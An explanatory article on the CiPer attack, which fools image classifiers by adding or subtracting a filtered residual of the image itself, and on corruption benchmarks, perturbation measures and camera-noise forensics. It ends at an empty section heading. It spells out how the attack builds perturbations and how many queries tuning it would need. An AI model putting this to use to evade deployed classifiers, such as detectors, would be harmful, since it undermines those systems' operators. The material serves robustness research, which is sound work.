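# Black-box attacks on image classifiers using natural imaging noise, and how they relate to corruption robustness

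## What are imaging noise, corruption and a black-box attack?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "frog" or "deer", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training fits these parameters to a large collection of labelled pictures. The classifiers do well on pictures that resemble the collection, but often much worse on others. Researchers who study corruption robustness measure how often a classifier fails on pictures degraded by noise, blur or bad weather. Those studying adversarial robustness look for small, deliberate changes that make a classifier fail on a picture that a person would still label correctly.

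*Noise Is Inside Me!* (Agarwal, Vatsa and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that belongs to both fields. The method, called Camera Inspired Perturbations (CiPer), filters a faint pattern out of a picture and uses a scaled copy of it to fool classifiers, assuming no knowledge of them. The paper attributes the pattern to the environment and the camera.

### Images, classifiers and accuracy

A computer stores a colour picture as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) lists CIFAR-10 among the most common datasets in this field. It holds 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, sorted into ten classes, so each picture is a list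 of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. One can treat this list as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a change to the picture as a move to another point. ImageNet, with more than 14 million photographs, is the usual large-scale counterpart. A photograph cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, is a list of 150,528 numbers.

A classifier is a function f from such an array x to a label f(x). It computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its accuracy is the probability that f(x) equals the true label y for a randomly drawn pair (x, y) from the relevant kind of pictures. Researchers estimate accuracy as the share of correct answers on a test set not used in training. The error rate is one minus the accuracy.

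### Imaging noise and corruption

Imaging noise is variation in pixel values caused by randomness in the light, the sensor and its electronics rather than by the scene. Two photographs of the same still object, taken a moment apart with the same settings, therefore have slightly different pixel values.

Corruption is a broader term than noise and covers any degradation that follows a rule independent of the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies each of 15 algorithms to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three of these add noise: Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. Four imitate the blur from an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving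 camera or a sudden zoom. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital group consists of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each algorithm has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a level, so each photograph has its own fog pattern, for example. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the images in the Gaussian noise set have slight compression damage.

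They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to measure how a classifier copes with degradation it has not met before. The scoring takes several steps. For one corruption c, the tester records the classifier's error rate at each severity and adds up the five figures. Fog hides more than a change of brightness does, so a raw sum would let the harder corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

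CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c)]

Here E(s,c) is the classifier's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. The average of the 15 values, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a worse network can score higher. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scored 104.4.

In the 2019 measurements ResNet-50, a much deeper network, had an mCE of 76.7, which means that it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on the corrupted pictures, not that it got 76.7% of them wrong. On clean pictures it made little more than half as many errors (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so a good part of its advantage disappeared once the pictures were degraded. Hendrycks and Dietterich also used a second score, which subtracts each network's clean error first to compare only the losses due to corruption.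 ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on it, slightly worse than AlexNet. These networks are old, and the figures describe the field when the benchmark appeared.

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on pictures drawn at random from a corrupted distribution. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn clean picture has no misclassified point within a distance ε. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as the lowest accuracy that any small change δ can produce. Read literally, their formula applies the same change to every picture in the test set, whereas Ford and colleagues' definition lets the attacker choose a new change for each picture, as most attacks do.

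The two ideas differ in how someone selects the change, though the change itself may look much the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention a 2017 experiment in which Hosseini and colleagues used impulse noise, a kind of corruption, as an attack that broke Google's Cloud Vision service.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker looks for an adversarial example, which is a picture x + δ that the classifier gets wrong although a person would still give it the original label. The array δ added to the original picture x is called the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose in advance. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, notes that evaluations usually assume that the attacker starts from pictures the classifier labels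 correctly and that the perturbation doesn't change the true label. The second assumption is reasonable for faint changes and less so for heavy ones.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters, and can calculate which small change to the pixels would raise the classifier's error fastest. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system. It calls the cases in between "gray-box", such as when the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters.

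An attacker who cannot look inside a classifier may still learn from its outputs. Some services return a score for every class, others return scores for only the few most likely classes, and others return only the label. NIST calls an attack score-based if the attacker sees scores and decision-based if the attacker sees only the label. Researchers have not always known how to use the extra information in scores, which ought to make an attack stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to a service that reveals only its top score, and the adapted attack mostly did worse than an existing one that used only the label.

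The remaining kind of attacker sees none of the model's outputs. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to evade a victim's detector but cannot test it on that detector first.

Researchers apply the word "black-box" to procedures that have rather little in common:

- A query-based attack sends altered pictures to the target classifier, reads the answers and adjusts the picture accordingly. By NIST's account recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.
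- A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a substitute classifier, whose parameters the attacker does have, in the hope that the target will make the same mistake. The attacker may download the substitute ready-made or train it, sometimes on the target's own answers.
- A no-query attack fixes the perturbation without consulting the target.

A transfer attack whose substitute was built without using the target would also fit the last description. It is clearer to call any attack that relies on a substitute a transfer attack, because the substitute indirectly gives the attacker a good deal of knowledge about the target. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) points out that transfer attacks commonly assume the substitute and target were trained on the same dataset, so the attacker implicitly knows the target's label set and input size.

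Papers do not make these distinctions consistently. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) distinguished interactive from non-interactive black-box adversaries, but gave the non-interactive ones the target's architecture and training procedure, which NIST would now count as gray-box knowledge. Suya and colleagues use "transfer attack" for every attack without interactive access. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark with 14,950 evaluations, tests only query-based and transfer-based attacks.

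The term "no-box" does not fill the gap. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) applies it to an attacker who makes no queries and does not have the parameters, a large training set or a pretrained model, but the attack in that paper still trains a substitute on a few pictures that the attacker collects. A later definition, in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), also gives the attacker some samples that the target would probably classify correctly.

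Few attacks worked without queries, data or a substitute model. Suya and colleagues knew of only one, which manipulated the frequency content of pictures (the balance between broad shapes and fine detail). *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) describes such a method, which weakens a picture's own fine detail and adds detail from a pattern drawn with ordinary plotting software. In CiPer, the pattern comes from the picture under attack.

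Attacks that researchers rarely study may not be rare in practice. In a study cited by NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

### The size of a perturbation

An attacker who may repaint the whole picture can always get a different label, so a success rate means little without a measure of how much the picture changed. Two measures are standard. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures when each is treated as a point. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. For example, Ford and colleagues draw the region of L-infinity radius 8/255 around a picture, in which no value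 differs from the original by more than 8 of the 255 steps.

The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. If one value in a CIFAR-10 image changes from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. If all 3,072 values shift by 8/255, the L-infinity norm is 0.031 but the L2 norm is 1.74.

Image engineers more often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, which equals the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values. Then

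PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(peak² / MSE)

where the peak is the highest possible pixel value, here 1. The scale runs backwards: a lower PSNR means a larger perturbation, and each 10 dB less means ten times the mean squared error.

Adding Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.001 to every value gives an MSE of 0.001, because the variance is the expected squared change. The inverse of 0.001 is 1,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3, so the PSNR is 10 × 3 = 30 dB. Values pushed below 0 or above 1 get clipped, which makes the true change slightly smaller. A PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to a ratio of 100, and so to an MSE of 0.01. The typical change to a value is the square root of that, 0.1, or a tenth of the range from black to white.

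| PSNR | Mean squared change | Typical change, in steps of 255 | L2 norm, CIFAR-10 picture | L2 norm, 224 × 224 picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.0001 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| 30 dB | 0.001 | 8.1 | 1.75 | 12.3 |
| 20 dB | 0.01 | 25.5 | 5.54 | 38.8 |

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves a picture of n values by an L2 distance of about σ√n. The last two columns follow from this rule, which Ford and colleagues use. Because the L2 norm of the same noise grows with the size of the picture, an L2 figure from CIFAR-10 cannot be applied directly to ImageNet. PSNR does not depend on picture size in this way.

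PSNR also doesn't measure how large the biggest individual changes are. Noise at 30 dB and a uniform shift of 8/255 have almost the same PSNR, but the noise changes about eight of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by more than 0.095, three times the size of the shift. PSNR doesn't measure how the changes are arranged either, so a slight brightening of the whole picture, a random speckle and a carefully computed attack can all have a PSNR of 30 dB. This is a weakness in a measure of visibility, but it is useful in experiments. If two perturbations have the same PSNR and one causes many more errors, the overall amount of change cannot be the reason.

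### Counting lost accuracy

Papers report the damage from an attack as either the percentage points of accuracy lost or the drop relative to the starting accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, it has lost 20 percentage points, and the relative drop is 20/80, or 25%. The same 20-point loss is a larger relative drop when the starting accuracy is lower. For example, a fall from 40% to 20% is a relative drop of 50%.

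Percentage points suit comparisons of what users would notice. The relative drop is closer to an attack's success rate, which is the share of initially correct pictures that the attacker spoils. The relative drop and the success rate are equal if the perturbation never turns a wrong answer into a right one. In their abstract, Agarwal and colleagues report a loss of "more than 33%" for VGG-16, a widely used network, on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. That figure could mean percentage points or a relative drop. For a network that began at 60% accuracy, a loss of 33 points would leave 27%, and a relative drop of 33% would leave 40%.

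Agarwal and colleagues make the unusual claim that their attack is independent of the model and fast enough for real-time use. The attacker has a picture and a set of ordinary image filters, but no access to the classifier's parameters, scores or labels. The 2020 paper tested whether knowledge of the input image alone can produce an adversarial example. Adding random noise requires even less and also makes classifiers fail on some pictures, so a fall in accuracy would not by itself show that the pattern from the picture mattered.

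## How does the attack make a perturbation from the image itself?

CiPer needs a picture I with values between 0 and 1, an image filter F, a number φ between 0 and 1, and a choice between adding and subtracting. An image filter is a procedure that computes a new value for each pixel from the old values around it. Agarwal and colleagues tried seven of them, all standard tools for smoothing pictures or finding edges. The attack has five steps:

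1. Filter the picture to get F(I), a second picture of the same size.
2. Subtract the filtered picture from the original, pixel by pixel: N = I − F(I). The array N is the filter residual, which CiPer treats as noise.
3. Multiply N by φ.
4. Add φN to the original picture (CiPer-P) or subtract φN from it (CiPer-S).
5. Clip values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so that the result is still a valid picture.

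None of these steps uses the classifier. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) call such an attack model-independent and write it as δ = A(x), because the perturbation δ depends only on the image x. CiPer has this form if the attacker fixes the filter, the sign and the value of φ beforehand. An image then gets the same perturbation whether the target is VGG-16 or ResNet-50.

The attack also has no training stage, which is the basis of the claim that it works in real time. That claim is plausible because smoothing a 224 by 224 colour image with a 3×3 average takes about 1.35 million additions, nine for each of the image's 150,528 values.

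### A row of pixels without noise

The residual's contents are easiest to see in an image without noise. In this example, a row of six pixels crosses the border between a dark area and a light one, and the filter replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. At each end of the row, the filter uses a copy of the end pixel in place of the missing neighbour.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
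|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original I | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filtered F(I) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Residual N | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| CiPer-P, φ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CiPer-S, φ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The third pixel has neighbours of 0.2 and 0.8, so its mean is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.4 and its residual is −0.2. The fourth pixel's residual is 0.2. Every other pixel equals its neighbours, so its residual is zero. The residual can therefore be far from zero even without noise, because an averaging filter smooths edges as well as random speckle. This example doesn't show how much of the residual in a real photograph comes from the camera.

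Adding half the residual widens the brightness step at the edge from 0.6 to 0.8, and subtracting it narrows the step to 0.4. Either way, two of the six values change by 0.1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0033 and a PSNR of 24.8 dB. Adding and subtracting make exactly opposite changes, so they give the same PSNR on any image unless some values are clipped. Doubling φ quadruples the mean squared error and lowers the PSNR by 6 dB.

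Besides φ, the width of the window and the treatment of the picture's borders affect the result. A five-pixel mean leaves residuals of −0.12, −0.24, +0.24 and +0.12 on pixels 2 to 5, so it changes twice as many pixels, and the two at the edge slightly more. If the filter assumed zeros outside the row instead of copying the end pixel, pixel 6 would have a residual of 0.27, larger than the residuals at the real edge.

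### Why adding sharpens and subtracting blurs

Substituting N = I − F(I) into the fourth step gives, before clipping:

CiPer-P: I + φN = I + φ(I − F(I))

CiPer-S: I − φN = (1 − φ)I + φF(I)

When F is a smoothing filter, the formula for CiPer-P is that of unsharp masking, a common way to sharpen pictures in photography and printing. The University of Edinburgh's *Unsharp Filter* describes the method as subtracting a smoothed copy of the picture from the original, multiplying the difference by a constant k and adding the result back to the original. It recommends values of k between 0.2 and 0.7, and its demonstration uses a 3×3 mean filter with k = 0.7. CiPer-P with a 3×3 average filter and φ = 0.7 would change the picture in the same way. Values of φ up to 1 go somewhat beyond the recommended range.

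This kind of sharpening typically causes ringing, a side effect that looks like a thin dark line and a thin light line along an edge in a photograph. In the row of pixels, the values next to the edge fall to 0.1 on the dark side, lower than any value in the original, and rise to 0.9 on the light side.

CiPer-S takes a weighted average of the original image and its filtered copy. The filtered copy's weight, φ, ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the filtered copy. If F smooths, values in between partially blur the image. For example, at φ = 0.5 the third pixel moves halfway from 0.2 to its local mean of 0.4, ending at 0.3. Photographers use the same kind of smoothing to remove noise, so CiPer-S with a smoothing filter also removes some of the noise in a noisy photograph.

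Warnecke and Rieck describe the 2020 attack as one that uses filters for blur. This fits CiPer-S but not CiPer-P.

When the filter takes local means or medians, CiPer-S never needs clipping, because a weighted average of two values between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1. CiPer-P often produces values outside this range. For example, if the step in the row ran from 0.1 to 0.9, adding half the residual would give −0.03 and 1.03, which clipping would change to 0 and 1. CiPer-P therefore makes a slightly smaller change than CiPer-S at the same φ on pictures with strong contrast.

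If the filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so does the whole attack, apart from clipping. With the three-pixel mean and φ = 0.5, CiPer-S replaces each pixel with 2/3 of itself plus 1/6 of each neighbour. CiPer-P takes 4/3 of the pixel and subtracts 1/6 of each neighbour. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so flat areas keep their brightness. A steady brightness gradient, as in a clear evening sky, also stays unchanged, because each pixel equals the mean of its neighbours.

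Fine detail changes the most. In a row of pixels that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, neighbours differ by 0.2. CiPer-P raises this difference to 0.33, and CiPer-S lowers it to 0.07. CiPer-S weakens fine detail, as the training-free attack of 2022 does, but adds nothing from outside the image.

### The seven filters

CiPer-S can be derived as a blend of the image and its filtered copy for any filter F, but the blend blurs the image only if F smooths it. The seven filters differ a good deal in how much they smooth.

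The average filter replaces each pixel with the mean of a small square centered on it. The University of Edinburgh's *Mean Filter* gives 3×3 as the usual size, with larger squares for heavier smoothing. The filter reduces random variation but also softens edges, and one extreme value can raise or lower the means of all the pixels around it.

The integral filter takes its name from the integral image, a table in which each entry holds the sum of all the pixels above it and to its left. A program can then find the sum over a rectangle of any size from four entries. In the example row, the running sums are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.0. The sum of pixels 3 to 5 is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8, so their mean is 0.6, the same as the average filter's result for pixel 4. ImageJ, an image-analysis program, uses such tables to compute the mean of rectangular blocks. MathWorks' documentation for *integralFilter*,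 a MATLAB function, has a 7×7 average as its first example.

An integral filter may therefore be an average filter computed faster. Agarwal and colleagues report identical figures for the two in every cell, as expected if both computed the same local mean with the same window and treatment of borders. The name alone isn't enough to confirm this, because the MATLAB function also accepts boxes with positive and negative weights, which respond to edges instead of smoothing them. If the two filters are the same, the paper compares six different filters, and the agreement between these two is not independent evidence that the attack works.

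The median filter sorts the values in the window and takes the middle one. It leaves the example row unchanged, because the median of the three values around pixel 3 (0.2, 0.2 and 0.8) is 0.2, and the median around pixel 4 is 0.8. The residual is zero throughout, so CiPer has no perturbation to add. If the row had a single bright pixel, as in 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, the filter would erase it and leave a residual of +0.6 there. With this filter, CiPer changes thin lines, corners and isolated specks but not long straight edges. In a demonstration in the University of Edinburgh's *Median Filter*, a 3×3 median removed all the black and white specks from a picture in which 1% of the bits had flipped, with almost no damage to the rest.

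The guided filter smooths while preserving edges. He and Sun (2015), in *Fast Guided Filter*, describe it as a local linear model. Within each window the output is aI + b, where I is a guide image, which for plain smoothing can be the picture itself. In that case

a = σ² / (σ² + ε) and b = (1 − a)μ

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the pixels in the window and ε is a constant that the user sets. Each pixel lies in several windows, so the filter averages their values of a and b before computing the output.

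Suppose ε = 0.01. A flat patch with faint noise of standard deviation 0.02 has a variance of 0.0004, so a is about 0.04 and the filter outputs almost exactly the local mean. A three-pixel window across the edge in the example row has a variance of 0.08, so a is 0.89 and the filter mostly keeps the original values. The residual next to the edge is −0.022 and +0.022, a ninth of what the average filter leaves. A larger ε makes the guided filter smooth more, and a large enough ε turns it into a plain smoothing filter.

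He and Sun also use the guided filter to enhance detail. They take the part of a photograph that the filter removes, multiply it by five, and add it to the smoothed copy. In CiPer's notation, this is CiPer-P with φ = 4, four times the largest value the attack allows.

A wavelet filter splits a picture into a coarse version and the details needed to restore the original, usually at several scales. To remove noise, it shrinks or deletes the small details and reassembles the picture. The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, stores the mean and half the difference of each pair of pixels. The middle pair in the example row is 0.2 and 0.8, so the mean is 0.5 and half the difference is 0.3. If the filter deletes only details smaller than 0.1, it leaves this pair unchanged and the residual is zero. If it deletes details up to 0.4, both pixels become 0.5 and the residual is −0.3 and +0.3, so the threshold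 matters at least as much as φ.

The Laplace filter estimates the second derivative of brightness, the rate at which its slope changes, instead of smoothing the image. A common version adds the values of a pixel's four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero where brightness is constant. Near an edge, it is positive on the darker side and negative on the lighter side, as the University of Edinburgh notes in its page on the filter. If every row of the picture matches the example row, the filter returns 0, 0, +0.6, −0.6, 0, 0 for each row.

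The Laplacian of Gaussian, or LoG, smooths the image with a bell-shaped set of weights before taking the second derivative, because the Laplace filter alone is very sensitive to noise. A program can merge the two operations into one set of weights. MATLAB's *fspecial* function, which builds standard filters, shifts these weights to add up to exactly zero, so the filter's output is zero in flat areas.

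The average and Laplace filters are closely related. Subtracting the three-pixel mean from a pixel gives −1/3 of the second difference, so the residuals of −0.2 and +0.2 in the table are −1/3 of +0.6 and −0.6. In two dimensions, the residual of a 3×3 average is −1/9 of a Laplacian that uses all eight neighbours. CiPer with an average filter therefore adds or subtracts a Laplacian edge pattern.

### What the formulas leave open

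The equation N = I − F(I), taken literally, works badly for the Laplace filter because F(I) is zero in flat areas, so N equals the original image there. Subtracting φN leaves (1 − φ)I, so at φ = 0.5 flat areas lose half their brightness. Adding φN makes them 50% brighter, and clipping turns many of them white. The same happens with the LoG filter.

Sharpening with a Laplacian usually avoids this by treating the filter's output as the edge pattern, so that N = F(I), and combining it with the picture directly. With the weights described above, which have a negative number in the centre, subtracting the output sharpens the picture and adding it blurs the picture, the reverse of what happens with an average filter. Some programs use the opposite signs, which the University of Edinburgh's page treats as equally valid.

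The description of N has another ambiguity, which affects every filter. Agarwal and colleagues call the noise the "absolute change" between the image and its filtered copy, but their equation keeps the sign. With absolute values, the residual in the example row becomes +0.2 on both sides of the edge. The table shows the result of each reading at φ = 0.5, after clipping.

| Reading | Adding φN | Subtracting φN |
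|---|---|---|
| Average filter, N with its sign | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Average filter, absolute value of N | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Laplace filter, N = I − F(I) | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Laplace filter, N = F(I) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.8 |

With absolute values, the step at the edge stays at 0.6, so the attack neither sharpens nor blurs the edge. Adding them draws a light outline along the edge, and subtracting them draws a dark one. Warnecke and Rieck's own model-independent attack works this way. It uses the Sobel filter, which measures the slope of the brightness in two directions and combines the measurements into one positive number. The attack then adds or subtracts a multiple of the result. Subtracting it made the pictures darker, especially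 at the edges.

Before clipping, the signed and absolute readings give the same PSNR, because squaring removes the sign. For the average-filter attack on the example row, it is 24.8 dB. The equation is the more exact of the two statements, and the derivation of sharpening and blur depends on it, but anyone repeating the experiment should still run both versions.

The two readings of the Laplace filter give perturbations of different sizes. Subtracting I − F(I) at φ = 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.145 on the example row (a PSNR of 8.4 dB). This is more than 40 times the error of the average filter at the same φ, so comparing filters at equal φ does not compare them at equal strength. If a classifier fails on the image after this subtraction, the cause may be the loss of brightness rather than the extracted pattern.

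### Choosing the filter and the strength

An attacker can match the strength of different filters without consulting the classifier, because PSNR depends only on the picture. Ignoring clipping, the value of φ that produces a chosen mean squared error is

φ = √(chosen MSE / mean of N²)

For a PSNR of 30 dB, the chosen MSE is 0.001. On the example row, the mean of N² is 0.0133 for the average filter, so φ = 0.27. For the Laplace filter with N = I − F(I), the mean of N² is 0.58, so φ = 0.04. Although φ varies between images, CiPer still needs no queries if the attacker fixes the target PSNR, the filter and the sign in advance.

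The attack needs queries if the attacker chooses the filter, sign and φ by their effect on the target. For example, an attacker who raises φ in steps of 0.1 until the label changes must make a query at each step, which makes this a simple decision-based attack. A full search over seven filters, two signs and ten values of φ would take up to 140 queries per picture. That is few for a query-based attack, but a fair comparison would be with other attacks that use 140 queries, not with a single addition of random noise.

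Picking the best filter after the experiment raises the same problem. A researcher who tests all seven filters on a classifier and reports the most damaging one has used that classifier's outputs to choose it. An attacker who cannot query the target would have to pick a filter in advance, perhaps one that did well against other classifiers, and hope that the filters rank similarly on the target. That would be a weak kind of transfer attack, in which only the choice of filter, not the perturbation, comes from another model.

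The advantage grows if the attacker can choose the sign separately for each picture. Suppose that CiPer-P and CiPer-S each make a classifier wrong on 20% of the pictures it had classified correctly, but never on the same picture. An attacker who fixes the sign in advance then has a success rate of 20%, compared with 40% for one who tries both.

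## Is the extracted pattern really camera noise?

CiPer's name is based on the idea that subtracting a filtered copy of a photograph from the original leaves the camera's noise. The row of pixels in the previous section contained no noise but still had a residual, so the idea can't be entirely right. How accurate it is depends on how much noise a camera adds and how much of it survives in the small images researchers give to classifiers.

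### From light to image file

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a pixel that receives 100 photons per exposure on average may get 93 in one photograph and 108 in the next. This variation is called photon shot noise. The sensor turns the photons into electrons, and the circuits that measure the charge add read noise, an error that is about as large in dark areas as in bright ones.

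A sensor's pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity because the silicon is not perfectly uniform. The resulting pattern recurs in every photograph from the same camera, while shot noise and read noise change with every exposure.

Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, so the camera's software then estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which spreads each pixel's error to its neighbours. The software also adjusts colour and brightness, and often smooths away noise and sharpens edges. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off their fine detail. This removes some of the noise and adds small errors that do not come from the sensor.

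### How large the noise is

The usual model of the random part is the Poisson-Gaussian model, named after the distributions of shot noise and read noise. The variance of shot noise equals the expected number of electrons, s. If read noise has a standard deviation of r electrons, then

variance = s + r²

To convert this to pixel values between 0 and 1, let C be the number of electrons that produces the value 1. A pixel of brightness x collects s = xC electrons, and the variance of its value is x/C + r²/C².

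Suppose that C = 10,000 and r = 5. A bright pixel with x = 0.8 collects 8,000 electrons on average, with a standard deviation of √8,025, or about 90 electrons. In poor light, a photographer may raise the ISO setting, which amplifies the signal. If the ISO setting is 16 times higher, a pixel reaches the value 1 at 625 electrons, and x = 0.8 corresponds to 500 electrons. The table gives the results, assuming that r stays the same.

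| | Electrons | Standard deviation, in electrons | Standard deviation, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ISO, x = 0.8 | 8,000 | 90 | 2.3 |
| Low ISO, x = 0.01 | 100 | 11 | 0.3 |
| High ISO, x = 0.8 | 500 | 23 | 9.3 |
| High ISO, x = 0.01 | 6.25 | 5.6 | 2.3 |

These values describe the signal before the software applies a tone curve, which brightens the shadows. A typical curve raises x to the power 1/2.2. At low ISO, it increases the noise in the dark pixel from 0.3 to 1.6 steps and reduces the noise in the bright pixel from 2.3 to 1.2. This is why noise is most visible in the shadows of a finished photograph.

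The fixed pattern adds further error. If sensitivity varies by 0.5% from pixel to pixel, the bright pixel at low ISO is off by about 40 electrons, or one level on the 0–255 scale, in the same direction in every photo.

In the example row, the average filter left a residual of 0.2 next to the edge. That is 51 steps, more than 20 times the noise of the bright pixel at low ISO. Edges can dominate the residual even if they cover little of the picture. If 1% of the pixels have an edge residual of 0.2, they contribute 0.0004 to the residual's mean square, while noise of 2.3 steps in every pixel contributes about 0.00007. At high ISO, the noise contributes about 0.0012, three times as much as the edges. The residual of a full-size, grainy photograph may therefore be mostly camera noise, unless the camera's software has smoothed the noise away.

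### How forensic analysts isolate a sensor's pattern

To identify which camera took a photograph, investigators start with the same subtraction as CiPer. *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise* (Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, 2006) introduced a method that denoises many pictures from one camera and averages the residuals. The average is the camera's reference pattern, which serves as its fingerprint. An analyst then correlates this pattern with the residual of the disputed photograph.

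Averaging is essential because a single residual is full of scene detail. Suppose the fixed pattern has a standard deviation of 1 step, and the scene detail and random noise together have a standard deviation of 10 steps. The pattern then makes up about 1% of the residual's variance. Because the scene detail and noise differ from picture to picture, averaging M residuals divides their standard deviation by about √M and leaves the pattern unchanged. With 100 pictures the two parts are equally strong, and with 400 the pattern makes up 80% of the variance.

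In the 2006 experiments, a wavelet filter worked best because it left the fewest traces of the scene. Evenly lit, featureless pictures also give a cleaner pattern than ordinary photographs.

Lukáš and colleagues used about 320 images from nine consumer cameras to estimate how often the method identifies the wrong camera or misses the right one. They also studied how JPEG compression and changes to the brightness curve affect these errors. In *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, the same three researchers searched for the pattern region by region, reasoning that a pasted-in area would lack it.

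The success of this work doesn't support the claim that a filter residual is camera noise, because correlation can detect a pattern that makes up very little of the residual. In the example above, a single residual has a correlation of only 0.1 with the true pattern. Two unrelated patterns of a million pixels typically have a correlation of about 0.001 by chance, so 0.1 is overwhelming evidence that the pattern is present. In a 32 by 32 picture, chance correlations are around 0.03, so 0.1 is far less convincing.

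CiPer uses one residual from one picture, without averaging or a reference pattern, so it cannot separate the sensor's contribution from the scene's.

### Small pictures and scanned digits

Shrinking a picture removes much of its noise. Replacing each block of 8 by 8 pixels with its mean averages 64 values, so independent errors partly cancel and their standard deviation falls by a factor of √64, or 8. The noise of the bright pixel falls from 9.3 steps to 1.2 at high ISO, and from 2.3 to 0.3 at low ISO, which is about as large as the error from rounding to whole numbers.

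ImageNet pictures have usually been reduced this way before anyone makes small versions of them. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of 20 randomly selected ImageNet photographs, and 18 are exactly 500 pixels along the longer side. A 12-megapixel photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has to shrink eightfold in each direction to reach 500 by 375. Shrinking it further to CIFAR-10 size means averaging over blocks again.

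The eightfold figure assumes independent errors, but colour interpolation makes neighbouring errors similar. If each error covers a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, an 8 by 8 block holds only 16 independent values, and averaging them reduces the noise fourfold. A program that keeps only every eighth pixel would preserve the noise in full. Shrinking also brings edges closer together, so the scene's share of the residual tends to grow as the noise falls.

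CiPer cannot make up for the loss, because φ is at most 1. Camera noise of 1.2 steps, added back at full strength, gives a PSNR of about 47 dB. A perturbation with a PSNR of 30 dB changes the values by about 8 steps, so camera noise could account for only about 2% of the mean squared change. The rest must come from the scene or from processing.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which is a simpler case. The digits were scanned from paper forms in black and white, and the grey values along the strokes came from resizing the scans. The background is exactly zero, so an average filter leaves a residual only on and beside the strokes. If CiPer fools a classifier on MNIST, camera noise cannot be the reason.

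### An experiment to separate noise from scene

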